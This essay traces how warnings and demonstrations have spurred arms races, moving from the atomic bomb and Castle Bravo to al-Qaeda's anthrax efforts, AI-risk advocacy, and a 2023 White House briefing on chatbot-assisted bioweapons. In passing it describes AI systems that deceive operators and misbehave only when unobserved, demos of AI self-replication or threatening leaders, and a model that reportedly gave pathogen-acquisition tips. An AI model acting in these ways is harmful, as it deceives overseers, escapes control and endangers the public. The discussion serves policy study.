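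That memorandum contains most of the accelerant argument, which rests more on fear than on ambition. A British government committee code-named MAUD then checked the idea. Its members wrote that they began with "more skepticism than belief", but the MAUD Committee (1941) recommended that the work continue with the highest priority. It estimated that a bomb would need 25 pounds of uranium, that a factory would cost about £5 million and that the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee thought no nation would risk being caught without such a decisive weapon, even if the war ended sooner. It had no experiment to show anyone, because a bomb below the critical size does not explode.

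In Washington, Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the uranium committee, put the British reports in his safe without showing them to the committee's members. The Nuclear Museum recounts that the British emissary Mark Oliphant discovered this on a visit and bypassed Briggs. This campaign reached, among others, James Conant, a senior science administrator who had wanted to shelve uranium research until after the war. When presented with plans for a definite weapon in September 1941, Conant said that if somebody was going to make it, "we must do it first" (Nuclear Museum, *Moving Forward*, 2014).

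Conant's reversal is good evidence of an effect, since he gave up a position he had already argued for. His superior, Vannevar Bush, took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October, and the president told him to speed up research but not to start production. Pearl Harbor came two months later. By the spring of 1942 the project had plenty of money but too little time, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. The war therefore explains much of the project's scale, but Conant changed his mind before Pearl Harbor. The United States responded with acquisition and acceleration, and with denial through strict secrecy.

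American officials had heard warnings about a German atomic bomb for two years but spent very little in response. They acted once the British gave them estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need, what it would cost and when it could be ready. The German project never came close to producing a bomb, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing had he known it would fail.

### A danger to the builders

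In 1942, at a small meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. The heat might fuse nuclei of nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, and the energy released might fuse more of them until the reaction spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss this possibility with his superior, Arthur Compton.

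Meanwhile, Hans Bethe did the calculation. He told the journalist John Horgan that he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed (Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Teller and two colleagues later explained in a report that hot air would always lose energy to radiation faster than the fusing nuclei could supply it.

The calculation was incomplete because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Compton recalled that he and Oppenheimer had wanted further experiments, but nobody made that measurement until the early 1950s. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) conclude in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the physicists could not rule out ignition on the evidence available in 1945. Bethe, however, said he was completely certain at the first test that ignition would not happen, and worried only that a part he had helped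 design might fail.

The episode is a rare example of builders confronting a danger that would have killed them too while racing an enemy they feared, and they did not slow down. In the inequality that compares the gain from racing with the loss, the calculation reduced the added chance of disaster to almost nothing, so nobody had to weigh the end of the world against a German victory. Compton may have been ready to do so. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported him saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run such a risk, although Bethe insisted that she had misunderstood him.

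### The Franck Report, Hiroshima and Stalin

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered and the American bomb was weeks from its first test. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote to the government about how the world should learn of the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed exploding one in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. The United States could then say that it had the weapon, had not used it, and would renounce it if other nations accepted supervision.

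Franck and colleagues didn't think even a harmless demonstration of the bomb was safe in itself. Without an agreement on international control, they expected the arms race to be under way by "the morning after our first demonstration". If the government thought control unlikely, they advised it to put off any demonstration for as long as possible, so that other countries would join the race reluctantly and without knowing that the bomb worked. They allowed that delay might be a mistake if the public would not pay for further research without seeing what the bomb could do. They thought a demonstration could either encourage caution or speed up the race, depending on the prospects for international control.

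The government's scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer and Compton, replied that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war. On 21 June the committee in charge of atomic policy decided to use the bomb on Japan without warning. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), neither the advisers nor the committee seriously considered the proposals for international control. They judged the demonstration as a way to defeat Japan, whereas Franck's group had wanted it mainly for its effect on what happened after the war.

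Stalin knew a great deal about the atomic bomb before the United States used it. Soviet spies had obtained the MAUD report, and he restarted nuclear research in 1942 while German armies were advancing into his country, according to The New York Review of Books. The spy Klaus Fuchs had also passed on the planned date of the first American test and the intention to use the bomb on Japan. But the historian David Holloway found that Stalin and his closest colleagues did not understand what the bomb would mean for international politics until they saw it used. Stalin then told Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, "Ask for whatever you like," according to a Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) account of Holloway's findings. Funding that had been scarce for years became available immediately.

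The Soviet effort was racing by any definition, and it exposed workers at the country's first plutonium plant to terrible doses of radiation. It is also the best evidence in nuclear history that seeing a capability can spur a state to act when reading about it does not. Before Hiroshima, three years of excellent intelligence had led only to a modest programme under Kurchatov.

Demonstrating the atomic bomb in a desert or on a barren island, instead of bombing Hiroshima, might have helped the later negotiations, but it probably would not have stopped the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. Franck's group feared that a surprise attack would destroy trust, and Holloway says in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that the Soviet leadership saw Hiroshima as directed against them. But he also says that Stalin was troubled because the bomb had changed the balance of power,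 and Stalin would have seen that from a demonstration too.

The Soviet reaction also fits poorly with the race models of Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which a state that learns it is far behind tends to slow down. Stalin sped up in 1945, even though the American lead was large and obvious. This is probably because only one state can win in the models, whereas a country that came second in the nuclear race still got a weapon that could deter the first.

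Diplomacy began after the Soviet effort had accelerated. In March 1946 Acheson (1946), then under secretary of state, sent his superior a plan to put the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry under an international authority. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present it, changed the terms so that no country could veto penalties and the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Soviet negotiators wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. About two weeks after Baruch's speech to the United Nations, the Americans exploded a bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in front of foreign observers, some of them Soviet. By then the observers had already seen two cities destroyed, and the United States was still making bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own weapon in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Franck's group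 had guessed that rivals would need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

### Castle Bravo and the test ban

The best precedent for the caution argument is the accident at Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini on 1 March 1954. The designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. Bomb builders had relied successfully on calculation in 1942, but this time they wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Fallout landed on inhabited islands, on American weather staff and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September.

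The world already knew that both superpowers were developing hydrogen bombs, but it now learned that a peacetime test could poison people a hundred miles away, including citizens of the testing country and its allies. This evidence also had a different audience because it reached the public directly. In Japan, shoppers stopped buying tuna and tens of millions of people signed petitions against the bomb. On 2 April the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" in testing.

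Governments did not show restraint at first. The United States continued the test series within the month. In July the British cabinet decided to build a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb of comparable design the following year.

A few people in Moscow had drawn a more cautious lesson. Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes an article that Kurchatov and other Soviet scientists drafted that spring, warning that a war with hydrogen bombs could end life on Earth. It went to the party leaders, who did not publish it. The premier, Georgy Malenkov, had said in a speech on 12 March that a new world war would mean the end of civilisation, and within weeks he returned to the official line that only capitalism would perish. Rivals can learn the same thing from the same evidence, then, but a leader who says so in public may pay for it. (The Soviet Union's own test of August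 1953 may have taught its scientists as much as Bravo did.)

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took nine years to agree on a treaty limiting nuclear tests. They stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded a 50-megaton bomb the next month. In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

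Bravo helped bring about the treaty. The treaty addressed the particular harm that Bravo had exposed, and a separate test ban had not been a serious diplomatic proposal before Nehru's appeal. But the treaty came nine years after the test, and many other causes may have contributed, including the Cuban missile crisis and a shared wish to make it harder for more countries to get the bomb.

The treaty also required little sacrifice from the states that signed it. It did not limit how many weapons they could build, and it let them go on testing underground. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before, including one in Nevada in 1969 that, by Wiescher and Langanke's figures, was ten times as powerful as the first atomic explosion. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The signatories did not need to trust each other much, because each side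 could detect fallout from the other's tests at a distance. Negotiators had failed to agree on inspections for underground tests, which were harder to detect, so they left those tests out of the treaty.

### Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme

Warnings can also reach people who had not thought of the weapon. Frisch and Peierls worried about this in 1940, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it an "attention hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011), meaning that merely drawing attention to especially potent or relevant ideas increases risk, even if the ideas are already known. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways of doing harm, so an adversary has to search for the ones that work. Experts shorten that search when they discuss in public which threats worry them most.

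On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, wrote to its military chief that the group had noticed biological and chemical weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by often worrying in public about how easy they were to make. The letter, found on a computer that a journalist bought in Kabul in 2001, is unusually direct evidence that warnings can spur interest in a weapon. Pita and Gunaratna (2009), in *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, suggest that he may have had in mind William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who in November 1997 had held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington.

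A private message is stronger evidence than a speech, since al-Zawahiri had no obvious reason to exaggerate his enemies' influence in it. But it doesn't prove that Western warnings created al-Qaeda's interest. The group's military wing had a committee on weapons of mass destruction from the early 1990s, and Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The warnings most likely steered an existing ambition towards biological weapons.

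Al-Qaeda's programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement had a bachelor's degree and a laboratory in Kandahar, which the group abandoned when American forces arrived in late 2001. The programme never produced a weapon. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money, but the anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain.

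Al-Zawahiri got the idea of biological weapons from his enemies' public warnings, but he also came away with a mistaken impression of how hard they were to make. Anthrax weapons were much harder than he had gathered, and his group lacked the skill to make them. Worries about AI-assisted biology, which reached the White House in 2023, are largely that AI could supply that skill.

Withholding research can also alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one.

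### How AI differs

In 1939 fission had no commercial market, and physicists had to plead for $6,000 in funding. AI was already a well-known product with enormous private investment before officials saw most of the demonstrations meant to alarm them. No government in the 2020s needed a demonstration to learn that AI mattered, so a demonstration is less likely to cause a change as large as the one in Stalin's budget after Hiroshima. It can still steer a government towards a particular use of AI, much as Western warnings seem to have steered al-Qaeda, which already wanted weapons of mass destruction but had not decided which kind to pursue.

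AI's commercial value also makes restraint more expensive. A pause in AI development would hurt companies, their investors and the people who use their products, whereas no company lost sales when the superpowers stopped testing nuclear bombs in the open air. For the same reason, the Manhattan Project is an awkward model for a national AI effort, although advocates of such an effort invoked it in 2024 and 2025. Its managers had no market to protect and could classify nearly everything they made.

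Defence is the response most obviously missing from the nuclear cases. Frisch and Peierls recommended forming teams to detect radiation, but saw no real protection except having a bomb too. By contrast, software companies can often fix the flaws that a hacking demonstration exposes.

Verifying an AI agreement would be harder than verifying the 1963 test ban. Fallout drifted across borders, and anyone with the right filters could collect it, but training a model leaves no such trace. Even an equally limited AI agreement might therefore need the kind of inspections that the superpowers could not agree on.

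AI developers also have no equivalent of Bethe's calculation. He could answer Teller because physicists understood fairly well what happens when nuclei collide. No comparable theory gives the odds that people will lose control of an AI system, so an official who is told that the risk is negligible, or that it is grave, has to take more on trust than Compton did.

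## Early warnings that talk of AI's dangers would attract governments, 2010–2025

Some people who worried about advanced AI suspected early on that their own warnings might start a race. Until the 2020s they had few alarming systems to show, so they relied on essays, talks and books. These were forecasts, like Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, but the writers, like anyone giving a demonstration, had to tell people that AI would be powerful in order to explain why it would be dangerous.

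### The West Point footnote

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considered whether machines smarter than people might design still smarter machines, a process known as an intelligence explosion. He thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of will, because people might not want to build such machines or governments might forbid them. In a footnote, he described discussing with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, whether the American government would try to prevent advanced AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because holding back would only make a foreign power more likely to build the technology first. Chalmers added that an arms race might follow once people understood the consequences, and that on this reasoning the US government would fear a Chinese system far more than its own.

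This is thin evidence about governments, because Chalmers doesn't say how many people took part and cadets don't set policy. But the cadets knew about the danger, since it was the subject of the conversation. They apparently accepted that an intelligence explosion was risky and still expected their country to run the risk, much as in Tan's later model, where each side trusts its own system more than the rival's. As far as the footnote records, they discussed only whether the United States would hold back alone, and nobody raised an agreement with the foreign power.

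Carl Shulman (2011) of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an early AI-safety organisation, replied to Chalmers that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage, so an arms race could push states into very dangerous research.

### Whether to discuss an arms race in public

Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, quoted the West Point footnote while asking whether he should write about the subject at all. He expected governments to control AI development eventually, because no competent military would leave it in private hands indefinitely. A friend had warned him that if the idea of an AI arms race became widely known, governments might take it seriously and start one sooner. This is Bostrom's attention hazard applied to states instead of terrorists.

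Tomasik's gut feeling was that the risk was small. The basic idea was already in popular films, so nobody could contain it, and governments would need to understand the technology before they could verify any agreement about it. He also thought that warning of an arms race was a more persuasive way to argue for international cooperation than appealing to goodwill. He had never heard anyone criticise military analysts for discussing arms races in public, although he admitted that analysts who thought it dangerous might keep quiet. Governments that started thinking decades ahead would have time to negotiate and less reason to panic. Most AI research was public at the time, so a country would lose little by waiting.

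That last reason was probably his best, but it no longer holds. Governments don't have decades anymore, and in 2026 American officials treated a lead of several months as something they could lose.

Tomasik first posted *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* on LessWrong, an online forum where many of the people worried about AI met, after asking two people privately whether he should. One reader questioned his decision to publish the idea when the main open question was whether to publish it. Another replied that posting on a forum was hardly the same as campaigning in government circles. A third complained that nobody could warn of the dangers of AI "without bragging of their power". A fourth thought governments might overlook AI until it was too late, since most were still coming to terms with the internet, and suggested encouraging them to overlook it. Tomasik was less sure that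 this would help, because two governments could at least negotiate repeatedly, whereas many private developers might never coordinate.

The economist James Miller replied with scenarios from his book *Singularity Rising*. In one, an American president tells the Chinese premier everything he knows about the dangers of China's AI programme and urges him to slow down. The premier denies having a programme and probably thinks the president is lying to gain time. The president admits he would have been willing to lie for that purpose. The caution argument depends on rivals learning the same thing, but, as in Miller's scenario, they may not believe each other's warnings.

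In 2017, another member of the forum identified a weakness in Tomasik's point about films. People knew about dangerous AI from *The Terminator*, but the association made the idea seem laughable. The poster argued that an arms race would start sooner if the public came to believe that the first owner of advanced AI could take over the world, so the ridicule was giving safety researchers more time. The poster wasn't sure this was right, because safety research would also attract more talent and government money if the idea became respectable.

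Most of those who replied were unconvinced. One reader called the argument incredibly weak, because campaigners were spreading awareness of the risk rather than the capability, and nobody knew whether awareness among leaders would lead to a race or to cooperation. Another noted that atomic scientists' warnings had failed to prevent the nuclear race, but conceded that this was only one case. One proposed compromise was to educate only AI researchers. One sceptic doubted that the forum could change public opinion in either direction, and so considered the whole question a fantasy.

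The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made much of this debate irrelevant in practice. An organiser of protests for a pause in AI development later conceded that, if one could go back in time, it would probably be good to stop the idea that "AI can be very powerful" from spreading. But billions of dollars were by then going into AI and a very popular product was publicising its power, so the organiser saw little benefit in keeping quiet about the risks. Somebody replied that attention is a matter of degree, and that busy governments could still give AI less of it.

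### Karnofsky's two frames

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described two frames that lead to opposite AI policies, caution and competition, in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (September 2021). People who adopt the caution frame want more trust between the great powers, less investment in AI research, and careful thought from developers before they publish or scale up their work. People who adopt the competition frame want more investment in AI in countries they consider less authoritarian, and faster progress at companies whose leaders they trust. Karnofsky was drawn to both frames but feared that people would overrate competition by default.

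Karnofsky (2023), in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, explained how a warning can push a listener into the wrong frame:

1. You want a friend to accept that AI could soon be extremely powerful, and that building it too hastily would be dangerous.
2. The friend won't care about the second claim without believing the first, so you start with the first.
3. The first claim is also easier to understand, so it is the only one that gets through.
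4. The friend concludes that people or countries they like must build powerful AI first, and sets off to help them.

Nobody in this story is foolish or greedy. The friend has understood only half of a two-part argument, and that half alone is a reason to hurry.

Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this happen in several significant cases, but that he shouldn't give examples, so nobody else can check them. He worried most about people in and around government, especially in national security. He thought they cared most about keeping their lead over rival states, and much less about dangers that threaten every country at once, such as pandemics. They therefore take a warning about AI as a reason to build it first, in his view.

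He therefore advised against saying only that powerful AI is important and may arrive soon, or only that AI is dangerous without explaining how, because "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important". That implication is the first step of the accelerant argument, and his concern about it changed how he wrote. He raised the problem of AI systems with harmful aims before discussing how soon powerful AI might arrive, and he avoided actively promoting his essays, though he accepted invitations to talk about them.

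His remedy was to explain why an AI system could harm the people who build it. Understanding this gives listeners a reason to go slowly and work with others, which they don't get from hearing only that AI is dangerous. He wanted people to learn how a system could come to have dangerous goals and deceive its operators, because otherwise the idea sounds like science fiction. He also preferred repeated conversations with people who already trusted the speaker over messages that went viral.

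The West Point conversation suggests that better explanations of the danger may not be enough. The cadets and staff had been discussing a danger to whoever built the system, and still expected Washington to go ahead. They may have had only a vague idea of how the danger would arise, which is the problem Karnofsky was trying to prevent and one that better explanations would help with. Or they may have understood the danger well and thought the rival would build the system anyway, in which case better explanations would not help.

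Karnofsky also warned about false reassurance. He imagined developers responding to a series of worrying incidents by training their systems to behave better. The incidents become rarer and concern fades, but the systems have learned to cause trouble only when nobody will notice. A demonstration of deception therefore won't worry officials for long if they later hear that engineers have fixed the problem, unless someone has also explained why a clean test result might mislead them.

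Karnofsky conceded that one could argue that raising awareness of AI's risks had so far done more harm than good by attracting investment to AI, but he disagreed. He thought that without those efforts, the world might have more time before dangerous AI arrived, but hardly anyone would know about the major risks or be working on them, which seemed worse to him on balance.

### Landau-Taylor on companies and armies

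Two years later Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst who had known the movement from the inside, argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that raising awareness had backfired and was about to do so again. Landau-Taylor (2025) predicted that if campaigners convinced Washington that AI was the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, the government would "drive research and development for military purposes", as it had with every powerful new technology for a hundred years. It would not regulate AI to a halt, and the same researchers would continue their work in military laboratories.

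His main evidence was the founding of the leading AI companies. DeepMind's first investor was Peter Thiel, a donor to the Singularity Institute, who met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, another important donor to the movement, was a critical early investor in DeepMind. According to Landau-Taylor, OpenAI's founders took inspiration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who started the movement, and from a conference on AI risk. Two of those founders, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, had put their names to an open letter about AI safety at that conference only months before they helped start the company. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to the new organisation and Karnofsky joined its board, which fits the competition frame's advice to back developers one trusts. Several OpenAI staff left in 2021 to start Anthropic, again citing safety.

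Landau-Taylor also recalled asking two leaders of the movement in 2013 why their campaign wouldn't inspire people to speed up the research. Both already knew the argument and agreed it was entirely plausible. Neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the risk, or seemed especially interested in the question.

This history is good evidence that warnings can inspire entrepreneurs, but states have options that entrepreneurs lack. An entrepreneur convinced that AI will be powerful and dangerous can stay out of the field or try to build it more responsibly than others would. A government can forbid companies to build it, set conditions, protect likely targets or negotiate with a rival. Founders are also self-selected, since thousands of people heard the same warnings and people mostly remember the few who responded by starting companies. But similar self-selection could happen inside a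 government if the office most excited by a new capability is the one that takes it up.

We also don't know what would have happened without the warnings. Neural networks were already winning image-recognition contests in 2012, and Google had money and commercial reasons to develop them. DeepMind might have found other investors, perhaps a year or two later. To show that the movement sped up AI overall, Landau-Taylor would need to estimate that delay and weigh it against the safety research that the movement paid for. He doesn't attempt this, and it's hard to see how anyone could do it convincingly.

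His claim about the past hundred years is stronger. Tomasik had already quoted the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a military technology that it wanted and was able to pursue. But military research doesn't rule out later restraint. The United States ran a biological-weapons programme for about 25 years before President Nixon ended it in 1969.

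Landau-Taylor's own account gives a reason to doubt his forecast. He wrote that he and others had expected a race between countries, like the space race, but got one between American companies. The government had heard warnings for years without starting a military project to build AGI. This may be because the movement had hardly tried to persuade it. A reader sympathetic to the movement replied on LessWrong that most of its members had stayed away from government until two or three years earlier because they worried about military uses.

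Others on the forum disputed his assumption that campaigners wanted to buy time for institutions to improve. He thought American institutions were getting worse, but several replied that they wanted time for technical research on controlling AI, which accumulates even if governments decline. In *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a thread about the essay on another forum, a commenter added that slower progress would leave more time to learn from accidents that fell short of wiping out humanity. Another critic pointed out that many policy groups weren't seeking a pause. They wanted transparency, safety research and the groundwork for international agreements, and some wanted to slow China.

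A stronger objection is that even a clumsy government response might do more for safety than for speed. One commenter put spending on AI safety at $0.1 billion and spending on making AI more capable at $200 billion. On those figures, a government that spent an extra $10 billion on each would multiply safety spending by about a hundred but raise capabilities spending by only 5%. But this requires officials to spend heavily on safety, and those who have absorbed only the first half of Karnofsky's argument have no reason to. Governments can also speed up development without spending anything, by removing rules.

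### Marcus's "own goal"

In March 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a harsher version of the charge in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He wrote that campaigners who announced that AGI was near had given AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He thought this partly explained why Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had been so aggressive in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

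Marcus was building on an essay by Casey Mock. *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (BB, 2026) quotes Mock's view that after at least three years of this narrative, something like the dispute was bound to happen, whoever held office. Mock compared the audience to a six-year-old raised on a stream of McDonald's commercials.

Karnofsky thought the message that "AI will be powerful" was true but incomplete, while Marcus thought it was false, at least for language models, and that governments now wanted an unreliable product and were using it in war. What models did later in 2026 undercut Marcus's view. This matters for whether campaigners drew governments to AI. If AI had been as weak as Marcus believed, someone would have had to mislead officials about it, and campaigners would be reasonable suspects. Since the technology was powerful, officials could have learned that by using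 it.

Marcus offers no evidence of what Hegseth had read or heard. Marcus himself says the disputed uses were mass surveillance and drones that act without human supervision, and a defence official can want both without having an opinion about superintelligence.

### What a frightening demonstration would have to show

Once models began to do alarming things in tests, the debate shifted from how to talk about AI's dangers to how to demonstrate them. In 2025 members of LessWrong discussed "sufficiently scary demos". One proposed that a demonstration should visibly threaten particular leaders of several countries at once without landing its organisers in jail, more like a very good prank than an assault. The same member said it should also show that the system could direct itself, so that leaders wouldn't see "just" a weapon they would want to control.

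Threatening several governments together sensibly addresses the weakest part of the caution argument, because each government would know that the others had seen the same thing. The requirement about weapons is much harder to meet, because an intelligence agency would be eager to own a system that can threaten a head of state, and its only reason to hesitate would be the system's independence. Another member suggested that an AI system copying itself across the internet might be more persuasive, but feared that in the worst case companies would respond by racing.

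Even a well-designed demonstration may fail to surprise anyone. In a discussion on the forum in late 2024, one member argued that an expert who doubts the danger can always inspect the code and training data and say that of course the system behaved that way. Algorithms follow their instructions, the member reasoned, so every result looks obvious in hindsight. A sceptic in the same discussion more or less agreed, saying that he would never be persuaded by an AI system pursuing a goal it had been told to pursue, although he named other results that would change his mind.

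A more hopeful member compared this to explaining guns to someone who has never seen one. The person may follow the chemistry and study the blueprints and still laugh at the idea that a small piece of metal could hurt anyone at a distance, until you shoot an apple out of their hand. The reply was that some doubts are about people rather than the machine. A person may believe that nobody would be stupid enough to switch on a dangerous AI system, or that the authorities would never allow it, and no demonstration short of real deaths can refute that.

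Another contributor argued that what persuades doubters depends on what they doubt. Demonstrations of capability persuade people who think powerful AI is centuries away. Demonstrations of misbehaviour persuade people who think a very intelligent system would naturally be kind, though less so if the testers told the system to misbehave. Other doubters think humans would always stay in control, but nobody can safely show them a takeover.

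An official could therefore watch an impressive hacking display, give up the first doubt and keep the other two. They would then believe that AI is powerful and will stay obedient, the combination most likely to lead to racing. An essay on another forum in 2025 called this range of partial understanding the "valley of doom". Its author thought a government that barely noticed advanced AI might still slow it down over jobs or children's safety, and one that fully understood the danger might slow it down to survive. The author thought the worst outcomes were most likely in between, where officials grasped the strategic advantage and saw China, not the AI system, as the threat.

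The same author argued that an accident would help only if the public blamed the AI system itself. If people blamed terrorists, China or careless engineers, those who wanted faster development could argue that good actors needed better AI to counter bad ones. The outcome would depend heavily on who explained the event most persuasively in the first days and weeks.

Another suggestion was to distinguish between the power to do harm and the power to deter an enemy when talking to officials. Nuclear weapons provide both. An engineered pandemic virus offers almost no deterrence, because it would spread to the country that released it. If officials thought of superintelligence as more like the virus, they would have less reason to want it first. This argument might work for systems that nobody can control, but it won't work for a hacking tool, which its owner can aim at somebody else.

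One proposal was to describe a demonstration to officials before running it and ask them to agree to act if it succeeded. Officials who have said in advance what result would worry them can't easily call it obvious afterwards. But the agreement would also need to specify the action, or officials could keep their promise by ordering their own country's version of the demonstrated capability.

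## The 2023 biological-weapons briefings at the White House

In April 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a box of a dozen test tubes into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing. The tubes held ingredients that could start a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). A chatbot had given him the recipe. He told officials that such tools could help terrorists choose a dangerous agent and obtain the materials, and might soon help them devise worse agents.

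The chatbot was Claude. Anthropic had asked Casagrande's company, Gryphon Scientific, to look for dangerous knowledge in the model, and let him brief the government freely on what he found. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT professor, bought the DNA for him. Claude's answers had included tips on how to buy it. Nothing in the box could infect anyone without further laboratory work.

In the formal models, news of an offensive capability like the one Casagrande demonstrated encourages racing. But the US government responded mainly with defence and some restraint, which makes this the AI case most favourable to the caution argument.

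### What the model added

In December 2023, Rocco Casagrande described the underlying tests to a Senate forum (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*). His team wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of an attack and asked each at least ten times, because a chatbot's answers vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time. Versions simulating models from several months or a year earlier did significantly worse. Casagrande thought that a study a year earlier would probably have found little risk, and that models able to truly help an attacker might exist within a year.

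Casagrande acknowledged that a chatbot's correct answers don't prove it is more useful than a search engine or a library. To compare them, RAND and his team asked groups of researchers to plan a biological attack on paper, some with a leading model and others with only the internet. The groups with the model planned the operational side significantly better, but the scientific side of their plans was not significantly different. Few groups took part, and Casagrande told the senators that nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to answer the question.

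The chemistry blogger Chemjobber (2024) was blunter about the box, writing in *Biological weapons from AI?* that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak or a strawberry plant. Chemjobber also wrote that university libraries were probably a better source for a would-be attacker than ChatGPT.

The mockery is partly fair. The test tubes were the most memorable part of the briefing, but they mostly showed that lax sellers made DNA easy to buy, which an official could have learned without Claude. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts how a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name in 2006 to order a short fragment of the smallpox genome to a house in London.

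The box therefore overstated what the model added in 2023, but Casagrande's forecast was early rather than wrong. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a December 2024 review by researchers from Stanford, MIT and elsewhere still found no immediate risk from language models. By April 2025 OpenAI had concluded that its models were approaching the point where they could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorist attacks. In August 2026 the journal *Science* published a successful attempt to engineer new viruses with AI, although these viruses infect bacteria, not people.

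Publicity about such results could also give attackers ideas, as Western warnings seem to have done for al-Qaeda. But an overstated demonstration did less harm here than it might have elsewhere, because checking who buys dangerous DNA is worthwhile even if chatbots give attackers no help.

### An old remedy in a new order

On 30 October 2023, six months after the briefing, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. He directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to create a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which involves comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking that the customer is legitimate. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework.

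The order also required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, including on any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain. This rule was a light restraint, since it put a condition on development without limiting it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* that biological weapons also appear in the order's sections on assessing AI capabilities and on reviewing the security of federal data. CSET took this as a sign that the White House considered these weapons a major concern.

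Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* credits Casagrande's "stunt" with alarming White House officials and making them aware of the danger. This is a journalist's summary and doesn't connect the box to any clause of the order. Five weeks after Biden signed the order, Casagrande gave a statement to the Senate forum that mentioned neither the order nor the briefing.

Most of the remedy was older than the chatbot, as a short chronology drawn largely from Epstein and colleagues makes clear.

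| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2006 | A federal advisory board recommends tying research funding to the use of suppliers that screen |
| 2010 | The health department publishes voluntary guidance for DNA suppliers |
| 2018–2020 | Officials start to review the guidance, let the review lapse and restart it |
| April 2022 | The department publishes a much broader draft |
| April 2023 | Casagrande briefs the White House |
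| 13 October 2023 | The department publishes the final guidance, still voluntary |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden orders agencies to make screening a condition of funding |
| April 2024 | OSTP releases its framework |

Outside experts were also pressing for action. Williams and Kane (2023) made five policy recommendations in *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, published two months before the briefing. Representative Anna Eshoo had already written to the White House about AI and biosecurity in October 2022.

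Biden made screening compulsory, at least for researchers with federal money. Fear of AI probably prompted the change, since OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presents screening as a way to manage the risks of AI. The box may have contributed to that fear, but so may Eshoo's letter, the memory of Covid-19 and the AI companies' own warnings. Outsiders can't separate these influences without officials' notes or early drafts of the order.

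The order set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at a thousandth of the computing power that applied to other models. Casagrande had tested a general-purpose chatbot, so his results gave no particular reason for that rule. This suggests that officials were also listening to other people.

### After the repeal

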